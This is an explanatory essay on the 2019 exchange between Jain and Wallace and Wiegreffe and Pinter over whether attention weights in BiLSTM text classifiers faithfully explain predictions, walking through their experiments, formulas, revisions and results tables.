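# Yuval Pinter's 2019 exchange with Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace over attention as explanation

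## What did Jain and Wallace claim, and how did they test it?

Attention is a component of many neural networks that process language. It gives each word of a text a weight, which sets how much the word contributes to the summary the network uses to make its prediction. By the late 2010s, researchers in natural language processing often displayed these weights as a heatmap over the text, with darker colour on words with higher weights, and presented the heatmap as an explanation of the prediction. In 2019 four researchers argued in public over whether attention weights explain predictions.

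Sarthak Jain, then a doctoral student at Northeastern University in Boston, and his adviser, Byron Wallace, opened the argument with *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). Northeastern lists Wallace as an expert on machine learning in biomedicine, and the pair's test data included hospital records. They posted the paper in February, revised it in May, and published it in June at NAACL, the North American conference on computational linguistics. Yuval Pinter, then a doctoral student at Georgia Tech and now a senior lecturer at Ben-Gurion University, answered in a Medium post. In August, Pinter and Sarah Wiegreffe, also at Georgia Tech, followed with a full paper, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019).

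Jain and Wallace concluded that the weights from a standard attention module don't meaningfully explain a prediction, and that researchers shouldn't use them as if they did.

### How attention works in a text classifier

Most of the dispute concerns one kind of network, a BiLSTM classifier with attention. Such a network might be trained to predict whether a film review is positive.

The network first replaces each word with a list of numbers (300 in most of Jain and Wallace's models). The BiLSTM, a recurrent network, then runs over the text in both directions and produces one vector for each position, called the hidden state, or $h_t$ for position $t$. Because the BiLSTM runs both ways, $h_t$ carries information about the surrounding words as well as word $t$.

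Next, a small scoring function with parameters of its own turns each hidden state into a single number, $s_t$. (In question answering it also takes in an encoding of the question.) A softmax then converts the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(s_t)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

The weights are never negative and they sum to 1. Three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds up the results, which gives one vector for the whole text. An output layer turns that vector into a prediction:

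$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

Here $\theta$ is a vector of learned parameters and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. An output near 1 means "positive" and one near 0 means "negative". Training adjusts the scoring function, the BiLSTM and the output layer together.

The heatmap colours word $t$, but the weight applies to the hidden state $h_t$, which in a BiLSTM is not the same thing as the word. The heatmap is appealing because the weights are part of the computation, there is exactly one per word, and they sum to 1, like shares of responsibility.

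### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) gave a more careful example of the practice in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*. (This is the same Wiegreffe.) Their network, which used a convolutional encoder instead of a BiLSTM, assigned diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. It computed separate attention weights for each code, so a user could see which snippet of the summary the network had weighted most for an aneurysm, for example. The team showed a physician snippets from four methods for 100 predicted codes, without saying which method had produced which, and asked him to pick those that adequately explained the code.

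The physician marked 46 of the attention snippets as informative, and 48 of the snippets from a method that looked for the words most similar to the code's official description. That second method did not use the network, though its score was helped by the team dropping cases in which it found no match. So a physician can judge whether a snippet is a good reason for a code, but his approval is no evidence that the network relied on the snippet.

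Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard names for the two qualities. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on today's language models, still makes much the same distinction.

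According to a university profile, UMIACS's *Making AI More Understandable—and Controllable* (2026), Wiegreffe realised while writing her first paper on health records, probably this one, how hard it was to guarantee that an explanation was faithful to the model.

Other researchers had also qualified their claims about attention. Jain and Wallace quoted *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) as stating the common view that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". The original sentence limits this claim to tasks such as translation and summarization, where parts of the output line up with parts of the input. The parts of a film review don't line up this way with the single label "negative". Jain and Wallace left translation out of their tests and concentrated on classification, where they thought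 people more often wanted an explanation.

Jain and Wallace asked whether attention weights faithfully explain a model's output. They reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters to the output, and that replacing them with very different weights should change the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, the replacement weights explain the output as well as the original ones do.

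### Do the weights agree with other measures of importance?

By Wiegreffe and Pinter's count, the experiments covered eight classification datasets and two question-answering tasks, all in English. The classification tasks included:

- judging the sentiment of single sentences (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) and of whole film reviews (IMDB);
- telling hockey posts from baseball posts (20 Newsgroups), and world news from business news (AG News);
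- deciding from a discharge summary whether a patient had diabetes, or whether a patient's anemia was acute or chronic.

The average text length ranged from 19 tokens (words or punctuation marks) for the sentences to more than 2,000 for the anemia summaries. The classifiers worked reasonably well, so Jain and Wallace were testing models that had learned their tasks.

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. The first uses gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as the numbers representing a word change slightly. They held the attention weights fixed while computing the gradients because the heatmap shows one particular set of weights, and they wanted to know how much each word matters given those weights. The second, cruder measure is leave-one-out, which deletes one word, runs the model again, and records how far the prediction moves.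 Li and colleagues had also erased words to find the ones that mattered.

To measure how far a prediction moves, Jain and Wallace used total variation distance (TVD), which is half the summed absolute difference between two predicted distributions:

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i} |\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}|$$

The sum runs over the possible answers. With two classes, the TVD is the size of the change in the predicted probability. If the predicted probability that a review is positive falls from 0.90 to 0.70, the TVD is 0.20.

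Each text now had three rankings of its words, by attention, by gradient and by leave-one-out. Jain and Wallace compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of all word pairs in the text that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

On IMDB, the average tau between attention and gradients was about 0.37 for the BiLSTM. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on the order of roughly 68 in every 100 pairs of words, while random rankings would agree on about 50. On 20 Newsgroups, tau was only about 0.1, or 55 pairs in 100.

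Jain and Wallace also tested a much simpler network, an averaging encoder, which processes each word separately. With attention on top of that encoder, tau on IMDB rose to about 0.65. Both networks were tested on the same reviews, so the weak agreement appears when the encoder mixes information between positions, as a BiLSTM does, and isn't a property of attention in general.

Noise probably doesn't fully explain why attention had a Kendall's tau of only 0.37. Kendall's tau counts all pairs of words equally, and an IMDB review of average length (179 tokens) has almost 16,000 of them. Many will be pairs of words that hardly affect the output, so their order is close to arbitrary, which could lower tau. But the same noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, and Wiegreffe and Pinter, in their summary of the experiment, report that those two correlate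 well.

### Does the prediction change when the weights do?

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace replaced the model's attention weights with different ones, called counterfactual attention weights. They left the hidden states and the output layer unchanged and recomputed the prediction.

For each text, Jain and Wallace first shuffled the model's attention weights randomly among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. Texts with one dominant weight provide the sharpest test, because the heatmap highlights mostly one word and shuffling nearly always moves that weight to a different one. In many of these texts, the prediction barely changed.

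Shuffling only samples whatever arrangements chance throws up. Jain and Wallace therefore also searched on purpose for adversarial attention weights, which differ from the originals as much as possible while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged. For this they needed a measure of how different two sets of weights are, and they chose the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}[\alpha_1 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}] + \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}[\alpha_2 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}], \qquad \bar{\alpha} = \frac{\alpha_1 + \alpha_2}{2}$$

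KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_t p_t \log (p_t / q_t)$, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The JSD is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical, and reaches its maximum, the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69), when no word has weight in both. This maximum is the same for texts of any length.

For each text $x$ with original weights $\hat{\alpha}$, the search looked for $k$ alternative sets of weights, $\alpha^{(1)}$ to $\alpha^{(k)}$, that solve this problem:

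$$\text{maximize} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \hat{\alpha}] + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)}]$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}[\hat{y}(x, \alpha^{(i)}), \hat{y}(x, \hat{\alpha})] \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

The first sum pushes the alternatives away from the original weights. The second pushes them away from one another, so that the search doesn't return the same weights $k$ times. The constraint keeps the prediction within $\epsilon$ of the original. Jain and Wallace set $\epsilon$ to 0.01 for classification, which in a two-class task allows the probability to move by one percentage point. For question answering they set it to 0.05, because those models spread their output over many possible answers and small shifts add up to a larger TVD.

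In practice, they used gradient-based optimization to solve a relaxed version of the problem, with a heavy penalty for any alternative that changed the prediction by more than $\epsilon$. For each text, they reported the largest JSD among the alternatives that stayed within this limit.

Jain and Wallace open their paper with a negative film review that describes the film as a waste of time. The model's output is 0.01, meaning a one percent chance that the review is positive. Its attention falls heavily on "waste", and anyone looking at the heatmap would conclude that this word led to the prediction. Jain and Wallace searched for other attention weights for the same review and found a set that emphasized "was" but left the output at 0.01.

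An output of 0.01 means that $\theta \cdot h_\alpha$ is about −4.6, and any weights that bring the weighted sum to that value will produce the same prediction. If most of the weight is on "was", the hidden state at "was" must push the output layer toward "negative" about as hard as the original mixture did. The word itself could hardly do that, but its hidden state can because it also carries information from the rest of the review. So the model did not need its heavy weight on "waste" to call the review negative. A heatmap centred on "was" accounts for the output just as well, even though no reader would accept that word as a reason.

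On most datasets, a large share of the texts had adversarial weights with a JSD close to the 0.69 ceiling. The appendix shows pairs of heatmaps from several datasets, and in the classification examples the output changes by 0.001 to 0.006. Jain and Wallace also checked whether sharply focused attention was harder to replace, as it should be if the focus meant something. It was, but only slightly. Every dataset had many texts in which one word had a high weight but a quite different set of weights gave effectively the same answer.

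The results differed on the Diabetes task, at least for patients whom the model classed as diabetic. In those cases, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a great deal, and the adversarial search could not move far from the original weights without changing it too. Jain and Wallace conjectured that a few words in a discharge summary are very reliable signs of diabetes. The summaries average more than 1,800 tokens, so if the weights shift away from those few words, the weighted sum loses that evidence and the predicted probability of diabetes falls. Summaries for patients without the diagnosis have no such words, and the search again easily found very different weights that gave much the same prediction. Jain and Wallace called the positive cases "intuitively agreeable" and treated them as an exception.

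## What did Pinter object to, and what did Jain and Wallace change?

Pinter objected mainly to the experiments in which Jain and Wallace replaced attention weights, and much less to the rest of their paper. Neither his Medium post nor Wallace's reply was available, so what follows is his case as it stood in August, in the paper he wrote with Wiegreffe. In their first footnote, Wiegreffe and Pinter describe the post as a preliminary version of their theoretical argument. Their short summary of the paper, *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (AIhub, 2020), also refers readers to the post for some of the same arguments. The two contributed equally to the paper, so some of the points may be Wiegreffe's.

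Jain and Wallace's side of the exchange is in two revised texts, one in the NAACL proceedings and the other version 3 of their preprint, which they uploaded to arXiv, a public server for research papers, on 8 May 2019. Both contain passages that are relevant to Pinter's objections, though Jain and Wallace may not have written all of these passages in reply to him.

### What Pinter accepted

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation results, writing, "We find the experiments in this part of the paper convincing." This is a significant concession, because if attention agrees only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out, that alone counts against using heatmaps as explanations, regardless of any argument about swapped weights.

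Jain and Wallace were more guarded about this evidence than their critics were. In the proceedings, they decline to treat gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth, and they say that how strong the correlation should be is a subjective question. They also acknowledge that Kendall's tau is noisy, though gradients and leave-one-out still agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either, by about 0.2 to 0.25 on average.

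Jain and Wallace concede in one caption that a correlation with attention "does tend to exist, just weakly". Their abstract still describes attention weights as "frequently uncorrelated" with gradients. That is too strong for the table it summarizes, where the correlation was statistically significant for practically every text in IMDB, Diabetes and Anemia.

### A three-word example

The dispute over swapped weights is easier to follow with a very small case. Suppose a film review consists of the words "superb", "gripping" and "overlong". The output layer computes $\theta \cdot h_\alpha$, which is the weighted sum of $\theta \cdot h_t$ over the words, so each hidden state pushes the prediction up or down by a definite amount. Let those amounts be 2, 2 and −1. The attention module gives the words weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and someone then swaps the first two weights:

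$$0.8(2) + 0.1(2) + 0.1(-1) = 1.7$$

$$0.1(2) + 0.8(2) + 0.1(-1) = 1.7$$

Either way, the predicted probability that the review is positive is about 0.85. The JSD between the two sets of weights is about 0.31, a little under half the maximum. One heatmap is dark on "superb" and the other on "gripping".

Jain and Wallace would point out that a reader of the first heatmap will think "superb" mattered far more than "gripping", even though reversing the weights would have left the prediction unchanged. Pinter would answer that the network did put most of its weight on "superb", that "superb" does push the prediction upwards, and that both facts remain true even if "gripping" could have produced the same prediction. He would add that nobody has produced a network that computes the second set of weights.

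The weights still matter in this example, because moving the 0.8 to "overlong" lowers the sum to −0.4 and the probability to about 0.40, which flips the prediction. Random shuffling would do this about a third of the time. Jain and Wallace recorded the median change, which here would almost certainly be zero. The median can therefore be small even when many shuffles change the prediction.

### Weights from outside the model

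Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that the attention weights Jain and Wallace replaced depend on the rest of the network, because all its parts are trained together and come to rely on each other. Attention was worth examining because training had led the network to weight certain words. They argued that replacing the weights removes this link between the weights and training.

The scoring function applies the same formula to every hidden state, so identical hidden states would get identical weights. In the three-word review, "superb" got eight times the weight of "gripping", so their hidden states must differ in a way that affects the scoring function but not the output layer. Reversing the weights would require a different scoring function. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that because Jain and Wallace had not shown that training could produce one, they had not shown that an adversarial *model*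 exists.

Jain and Wallace changed the attention scores after training had finished, which broke the fit between parts of the model that had trained together. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) is therefore not quite right when it restates Pinter's objection as a complaint that changing only the attention scores disrupts the model's training.

In the proceedings, Jain and Wallace concede that their adversarial weights "may themselves be unlikely under the attention module parameters". The wording is loose, because a trained attention module computes only one set of weights for a given text, which makes any other set impossible for that module, not just unlikely. It is more useful to ask whether a module with different parameters, trained on the same data, would compute such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter later tried to train one.

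Jain and Wallace still held that if quite different heatmaps go with the same prediction, nobody can conclude that the model made the prediction *because* it attended to particular words. This seems right, at least if "because" means that other weights would have led to another output. Moving the weight from "superb" to "gripping" leaves the probability at 0.85, whether or not any trained module would produce those weights. Pinter's objection counts more against the stronger claim that the swapped weights explain the output just as well as the originals. The swapped weights are a poor account of what a model did, since no model computed them.

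### "An explanation" and "the explanation"

Jain and Wallace's argument also relied on exclusivity, the requirement that a prediction have only one explanation, or a few closely related ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter trace this requirement to earlier work by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), which Jain and Wallace cite. Wiegreffe and Pinter rejected it, writing that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", since a second explanation does not make the first one false or meaningless.

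This works well for "superb" and "gripping", since a reader would accept either word as a reason, but less well for the review that opens Jain and Wallace's paper, where the adversarial weights shift attention from "waste" to "was". Even if the hidden state at "was" carries information from "waste", the heatmap colours a word that is not the source of the evidence, which is a serious fault in an explanation made of coloured words.

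Wiegreffe and Pinter cite Cynthia Rudin and Mark Riedl, two researchers on explainable AI, for a definition of explanation that requires only a plausible reconstruction of a decision. Under this definition, an explanation need not be the only one possible, and researchers should judge a heatmap by asking people about it, which Jain and Wallace had not done.

Jain and Wallace, however, had written about which words are "responsible" for an output. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the exclusivity requirement is well defined for this stricter sense. They also accept that if a model can produce several quite different sets of weights for the same prediction, its attention does not reveal how it gets from input to output. So where faithfulness is the standard, the two sides were closer than their papers' titles suggest, but they still disagreed about whether Jain and Wallace had shown that a model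 can produce such different weights.

Jain and Wallace's revisions brought their paper closer to Pinter's position on this point. In an earlier preprint, they had written that "both waste and was cannot simultaneously be responsible" for the prediction. In the proceedings, they removed that sentence and called the heatmap misleading only insofar as other weights would have given an equivalent prediction. In the preprint, they had also doubted that the original weights offer any meaningful explanation if swapping them does not change the output. In the proceedings, they wrote that the original weights "do not provide unique explanation for predictions", a much weaker claim that Pinter had little reason to dispute.

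In the proceedings, Jain and Wallace also admit that several plausible explanations may exist. They maintain that the model should then highlight all of them, but allow that others may be satisfied with a "sufficient" explanation, one that is enough to support the prediction even if other parts of the text would be too. In version 3, they raise the same possibility again when they introduce the adversarial weights.

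In the three-word review, weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 also give 1.7, and they highlight both of the words that push the prediction upwards. But ordinary training only rewards correct predictions, and these weights predict no better than the two lopsided sets. Training therefore does not particularly encourage a standard attention module to spread its weight over all the evidence. If a good explanation has to do that, as Jain and Wallace thought, standard attention will provide one only by chance.

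### How much freedom the search had

Pinter's remaining objection was that the adversarial search was bound to succeed. An IMDB review of average length has 179 tokens, and a two-class model reduces their weighted hidden states to a single number. The weights must sum to 1, so 178 of them are free to vary. Holding the output fixed normally removes one more degree of freedom, which leaves 177 directions in which the weights can move without changing the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter were not surprised that Jain and Wallace found adversarial weights.

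With three words there is only one such direction. Any way of dividing 0.9 between "superb" and "gripping" gives 1.7, and the division furthest from the original, with nothing on "superb", has a JSD of about 0.46. A longer text has many more such directions. Jain and Wallace also ran the search separately on each text, so they never had to find a single rule for assigning weights that would work across a whole dataset.

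As evidence, Wiegreffe and Pinter point to question answering on CNN news stories, the most open-ended of the tasks. The output there covers many possible answers, and random shuffling was much less likely to leave it unchanged. They also found that in the adversarial heatmaps for question answering in Jain and Wallace's appendix, the weight had only moved to another occurrence of the correct answer. In one example, a two-sentence story says that John and Sandra each travel to the garden, and the question asks where Sandra is, so a heatmap that highlights either mention of "garden" highlights the correct answer.

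Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace gave no baseline for normal variation. Two copies of the same network, trained from different random starting values, may predict equally well but weight the words differently. Without knowing how much the weights of such copies usually differ, it is hard to tell whether a JSD of 0.6 is unusual.

Jain and Wallace did not answer this complaint in their revisions. None of the limitations they list in the proceedings concerns the separate search for each text, the single output number or the variation between training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter, who were working from version 3, still made the complaint in August.

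A change between two versions of Jain and Wallace's paper is a hint that the missing baseline matters. One of their question-answering tasks, from a collection of short artificial stories called bAbI, requires a model to combine two facts. For this task, they reported an average tau between attention and gradients of 0.25 in an earlier preprint and −0.02 in the proceedings. The model's accuracy rose from 0.48 to 0.65 between versions, so they had presumably retrained it, perhaps with different settings. The change in tau is large for a number that is supposed to describe how attention behaves on a task, though it isn't a clean measurement of random variation.

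### What changed from version to version

Jain and Wallace uploaded version 2 of the preprint on 4 April 2019 and version 3 on 8 May. A third wording appears in the proceedings.

| | Version 2 | Proceedings | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifies "faithful" explanation | No | No | Yes |
| Limits the claims to models with recurrent encoders, such as BiLSTMs | No | Yes | Yes |
| How counterfactual weights often affect the output | "no effect" | "no effect" | "modest effects" |
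| Grants that adversarial weights may be unlikely and that several explanations may exist | No | Yes | Yes |
| Thanks Pinter and Wiegreffe | No | No | Yes |

Adding the word "faithful" rules out the definition under which an explanation need only be plausible, and with it Pinter's easiest argument against exclusivity. "Modest effects" is more accurate than "no effect", because shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006 even in the review with "waste" and "was", and it changed some predictions a great deal on the Diabetes task.

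Jain and Wallace probably limited their claim to recurrent encoders more because of their own data than because of Pinter. The main table in the earlier preprint covered only the BiLSTM. In the proceedings version, they added the averaging encoder, which had much higher correlations.

Other changes have no evident connection with Pinter's objections. Jain and Wallace added a footnote saying that they did not mean to single anyone out, since Wallace himself had presented attention as a source of interpretability in a 2016 paper with Ye Zhang and Iain Marshall. They also corrected their description of a study by Pappas and Popescu-Belis (2016). In the earlier preprint, they cited it as finding a low correlation between human attention and a model's attention, but in the proceedings version they cited it as finding a fairly strong correlation when the humans agreed with one another.

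Jain and Wallace kept the title and the abstract's sweeping conclusion. The abstract does not mention recurrent encoders or any of the concessions.

It is hard to tell which changes Pinter prompted. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that Jain and Wallace uploaded version 3 after the online discussion, and that it addresses some of the issues in the post. They call it a "post-conference" version, but the main NAACL 2019 conference opened on 3 June, almost four weeks after the upload. They may have meant that it came after the text prepared for the conference.

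That text already contains the two passages that read most like replies to Pinter, about unlikely weights and multiple explanations, but in it Jain and Wallace thank only Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher who had commented on a draft. NAACL's deadline for final papers was 3 April. If Jain and Wallace met it and never replaced the file, they had written both passages by then, although they left them out of the preprint they uploaded the next day. They may just as well have sent in a later file. The changes found only in version 3, chiefly "faithful" and "modest effects", are the safest to connect with the online discussion, though Pinter may not have been the only influence on them. In version 3, Jain and Wallace thank Sofia Serrano and Raymond Mooney as well as Pinter and Wiegreffe. Serrano was working on the same question and published *Is Attention Interpretable?* with Noah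 Smith that year.

The two papers mention the discussion and name some of the people involved, but they do not reproduce it. Medium is the only platform Wiegreffe and Pinter mention. They thank Yoav Goldberg for early comments on the idea behind the post, and the "online community" for discussing it afterwards. They single out Jain and Wallace for their active engagement, and for releasing code good enough that Wiegreffe and Pinter could quickly reproduce and modify the experiments.

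## What did Wiegreffe and Pinter's own experiments find?

Wiegreffe and Pinter designed four tests based on their objections. They used only two-class tasks and BiLSTM models, with six of Jain and Wallace's datasets: Diabetes, Anemia, IMDB, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), AG News and 20 Newsgroups. They left out a dataset of tweets about drug reactions because the tweets were no longer available. Their retrained models scored close to the published results.

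The scores are F1 scores for the positive class. F1 combines the share of the model's positive labels that are correct with the share of truly positive texts that the model labels positive. A perfect model scores 1.

### Does the task need attention?

Wiegreffe and Pinter first retrained each model with uniform attention, so that each word in a 100-word text, for example, had a fixed weight of 0.01. If learned attention helps a model, its score should fall without it. If the score hardly falls, they argued, the weights are not worth using as an explanation, and the fact that Jain and Wallace could swap them without affecting the predictions proves little.

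| Dataset | F1 with learned attention | F1 with uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

The fall of 0.008 on 20 Newsgroups amounts to roughly three more mistakes in a test set of 334 posts. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote, "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and dropped both news datasets from the remaining tests. They kept SST as a borderline case, although its fall of 0.009 is barely larger.

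However, a network that could have performed well without attention may still come to depend on it. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, trained similar BiLSTMs with attention and substituted uniform weights only afterwards. F1 then fell by about 0.10 on 20 Newsgroups, over ten times the drop Wiegreffe and Pinter found when they trained with uniform weights from the start, and it fell to zero on Diabetes. This supports Pinter's point that the parts of a trained network rely on each other. It also weakens the case for dropping 20 Newsgroups, because attention heatmaps come from networks that were trained with attention.

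### How much do the weights vary between training runs?

Wiegreffe and Pinter supplied the missing baseline for normal variation by training eight more models for each task, changing only the random starting values, and comparing their attention weights with the base model's.

On SST, the weights stayed surprisingly similar from run to run, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those sentences are well outside normal variation. On Diabetes, the weights for patients without the diagnosis already varied widely between ordinary runs, so it is less impressive that an adversarial search could change them a lot.

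The Diabetes result also raises a problem for attention. If two equally accurate models highlight different words in the same discharge summary, each heatmap could still be faithful to its own model, so the variation doesn't refute attention as an explanation. But a doctor who takes either heatmap to show what matters about the patient is relying partly on the random seed used in training.

### Are the weights useful to a simpler network?

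If attention weights are arbitrary, they should be useless outside the network that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this by using them in a much simpler network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each word without access to its neighbours. The MLP had to combine its word vectors using a fixed set of weights for each text, in both training and testing.

They compared four sources of weights. Uniform weights and weights that the MLP learned itself served as baselines. The others came from the base BiLSTM and from an adversarial BiLSTM, which they had trained to attend to different words using the method described under the next test.

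| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the MLP | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Base BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the MLP performed better with the base BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. With the BiLSTM's weights, it also outperformed a full BiLSTM with uniform attention, which scored 0.706 on Diabetes and 0.879 on IMDB. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the weights capture something about the importance of words that doesn't depend on a particular model. The evidence for this is good on Diabetes but weak on SST, where the gain over the MLP's own weights is only 0.007.

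Attention weights can be useful to an MLP without faithfully explaining the original model's prediction. The BiLSTM computes its weights after processing the whole text, so the weights can carry information about the answer. For example, an attention module could put its weight on "was" in every negative review and on "the" in every positive one. An MLP could learn that a heavily weighted "was" means "negative" and score very well, though neither word is a reason for the classification. The base models probably did nothing this extreme, but a high score in this test would not rule it out.

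### Can a whole model learn different weights?

The last test takes up Pinter's main objection, that nobody had produced a model that computes the adversarial weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network, the adversary, to match the base model's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, training minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \text{KL}[\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b]$$

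The subscript $a$ stands for the adversary and $b$ for the base model. The TVD term penalizes the adversary for predictions that differ from the base model's, while the KL term rewards it for different attention weights, especially when it puts weight on words that received almost none in the base model. $\lambda$ sets how much the KL term counts relative to the TVD term. At $\lambda = 0.001$, one extra unit of KL offsets a change of a tenth of a percentage point in the predicted probability. At $\lambda = 0$, the adversary is trained only to match the base model's predictions.

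The adversary has a single set of parameters for the whole dataset, so it can't set attention weights freely for each text. Its loss doesn't include the correct labels, so it learns the task only by copying the base model's predictions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversaries at many values of $\lambda$. Their main results give the adversary for each dataset with the highest F1 among those whose weights differed from the base model's by an average JSD of at least 0.4. For the guide test they used the adversaries at $\lambda = 0.001$, whose own scores they report only in an appendix. The table below shows both.

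| Dataset | λ | Base model's F1 | Adversary's F1 | TVD | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Diabetes | 0.001 | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.051 | 0.646 |
| Anemia | 0.0005 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| Anemia | 0.001 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.030 | 0.576 |
| SST | 0.000525 | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| SST | 0.001 | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.038 | 0.623 |
| IMDB | 0.0008 | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |
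| IMDB | 0.001 | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter found that adversarial models do exist, most strikingly on IMDB. At $\lambda = 0.001$, the JSD between the adversary's attention weights and the base model's was almost nine tenths of its 0.69 maximum, and the adversary classified reviews as well as the base model did. On Diabetes, the exception, moving the weights that far lowered accuracy so much that the model did worse than a BiLSTM with uniform attention.

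Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, describe this test as showing that attention weights cannot change significantly without affecting performance. That is true for Diabetes but not for IMDB. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, gives a better summary, which is that the trained adversaries found different weights, but less distant ones than Jain and Wallace had found.

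### How to read the curves

Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the results as one curve per dataset, with JSD on the horizontal axis and TVD on the vertical. If a curve stays low until JSD is large, the attention weights can change a lot before the predictions change much, which supports Jain and Wallace. If it climbs steeply from the start, even a modest change in attention substantially changes the predictions.

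Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that the shape of most of the curves supports Jain and Wallace. On SST, JSD could rise almost without limit while the predictions barely changed. The clearest exception is the curve for patients with diabetes, which climbs early. This fits what Jain and Wallace had found for the same patients.

Wiegreffe and Pinter nevertheless called the per-text results "a considerable exaggeration", because Jain and Wallace's search reached a given JSD with much less change in the predictions than the trained adversaries did. Their example was a phrase from an IMDB review, "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". Jain and Wallace's method moved all the weight to a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gave substantial weight to several words. All the models gave the review a positive score above 0.998.

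Part of that gap, however, has nothing to do with attention. Jain and Wallace reused the base model's hidden states, so they could start from its exact prediction, but a separately trained network never copies another perfectly. Even at $\lambda = 0$, the average TVD was 0.011 on IMDB and 0.032 on SST. A fairer measure is the rise in TVD from $\lambda = 0$ to $\lambda = 0.001$, which was about 0.01 on IMDB, 0.02 on Anemia, 0.04 on Diabetes and less than 0.01 on SST. So on the two sentiment tasks, very different attention added about a percentage point or less to the difference in predicted probability.

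Tutek and Šnajder reran the experiment and found it hard to draw conclusions from. They pointed out that an adversary trained to copy the base model also has to copy its mistakes, which probably pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar attention. The results at $\lambda = 0$ are consistent with this, since the adversaries' attention weights stayed within an average JSD of 0.1 of the base model's although they weren't trained to match them. If Tutek and Šnajder are right, the test understates how freely attention can vary among accurate models.

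They also objected that a high JSD doesn't distinguish a bad explanation from a second good one. Moving weight from "superb" to "gripping" can raise the JSD as much as moving it from "superb" to "was".

*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) used the same loss in two ways. One was to copy the base model's parameters and freeze them, apparently leaving only the attention free to change, and the other was to train a new network. Both produced very different attention weights, but freezing the parameters greatly reduced performance. Pinter seems to have been right that the rest of the network has to adapt to new attention weights, which it often can when its parameters aren't frozen.

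### What the poor guides prove

Wiegreffe and Pinter's main evidence in defence of attention is in the bottom row of the guide table. They reasoned that if adversarial weights were a real alternative to the original weights, they should guide the MLP equally well. The adversarial weights did far worse on three of the four datasets. On SST, the MLP scored 0.592 with them, whereas calling every sentence positive would score about 0.67.

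The comparison is fair only if the adversary was a good model, and on Diabetes it wasn't. Its F1 was 0.690, against 0.775 for the base model, so it had lost much of what the base model had learned, and it is no surprise that its weights were poor guides. The adversary at $\lambda = 0.0002$ matched the base model's F1 and would have been a better choice, but Wiegreffe and Pinter report guide scores only for $\lambda = 0.001$.

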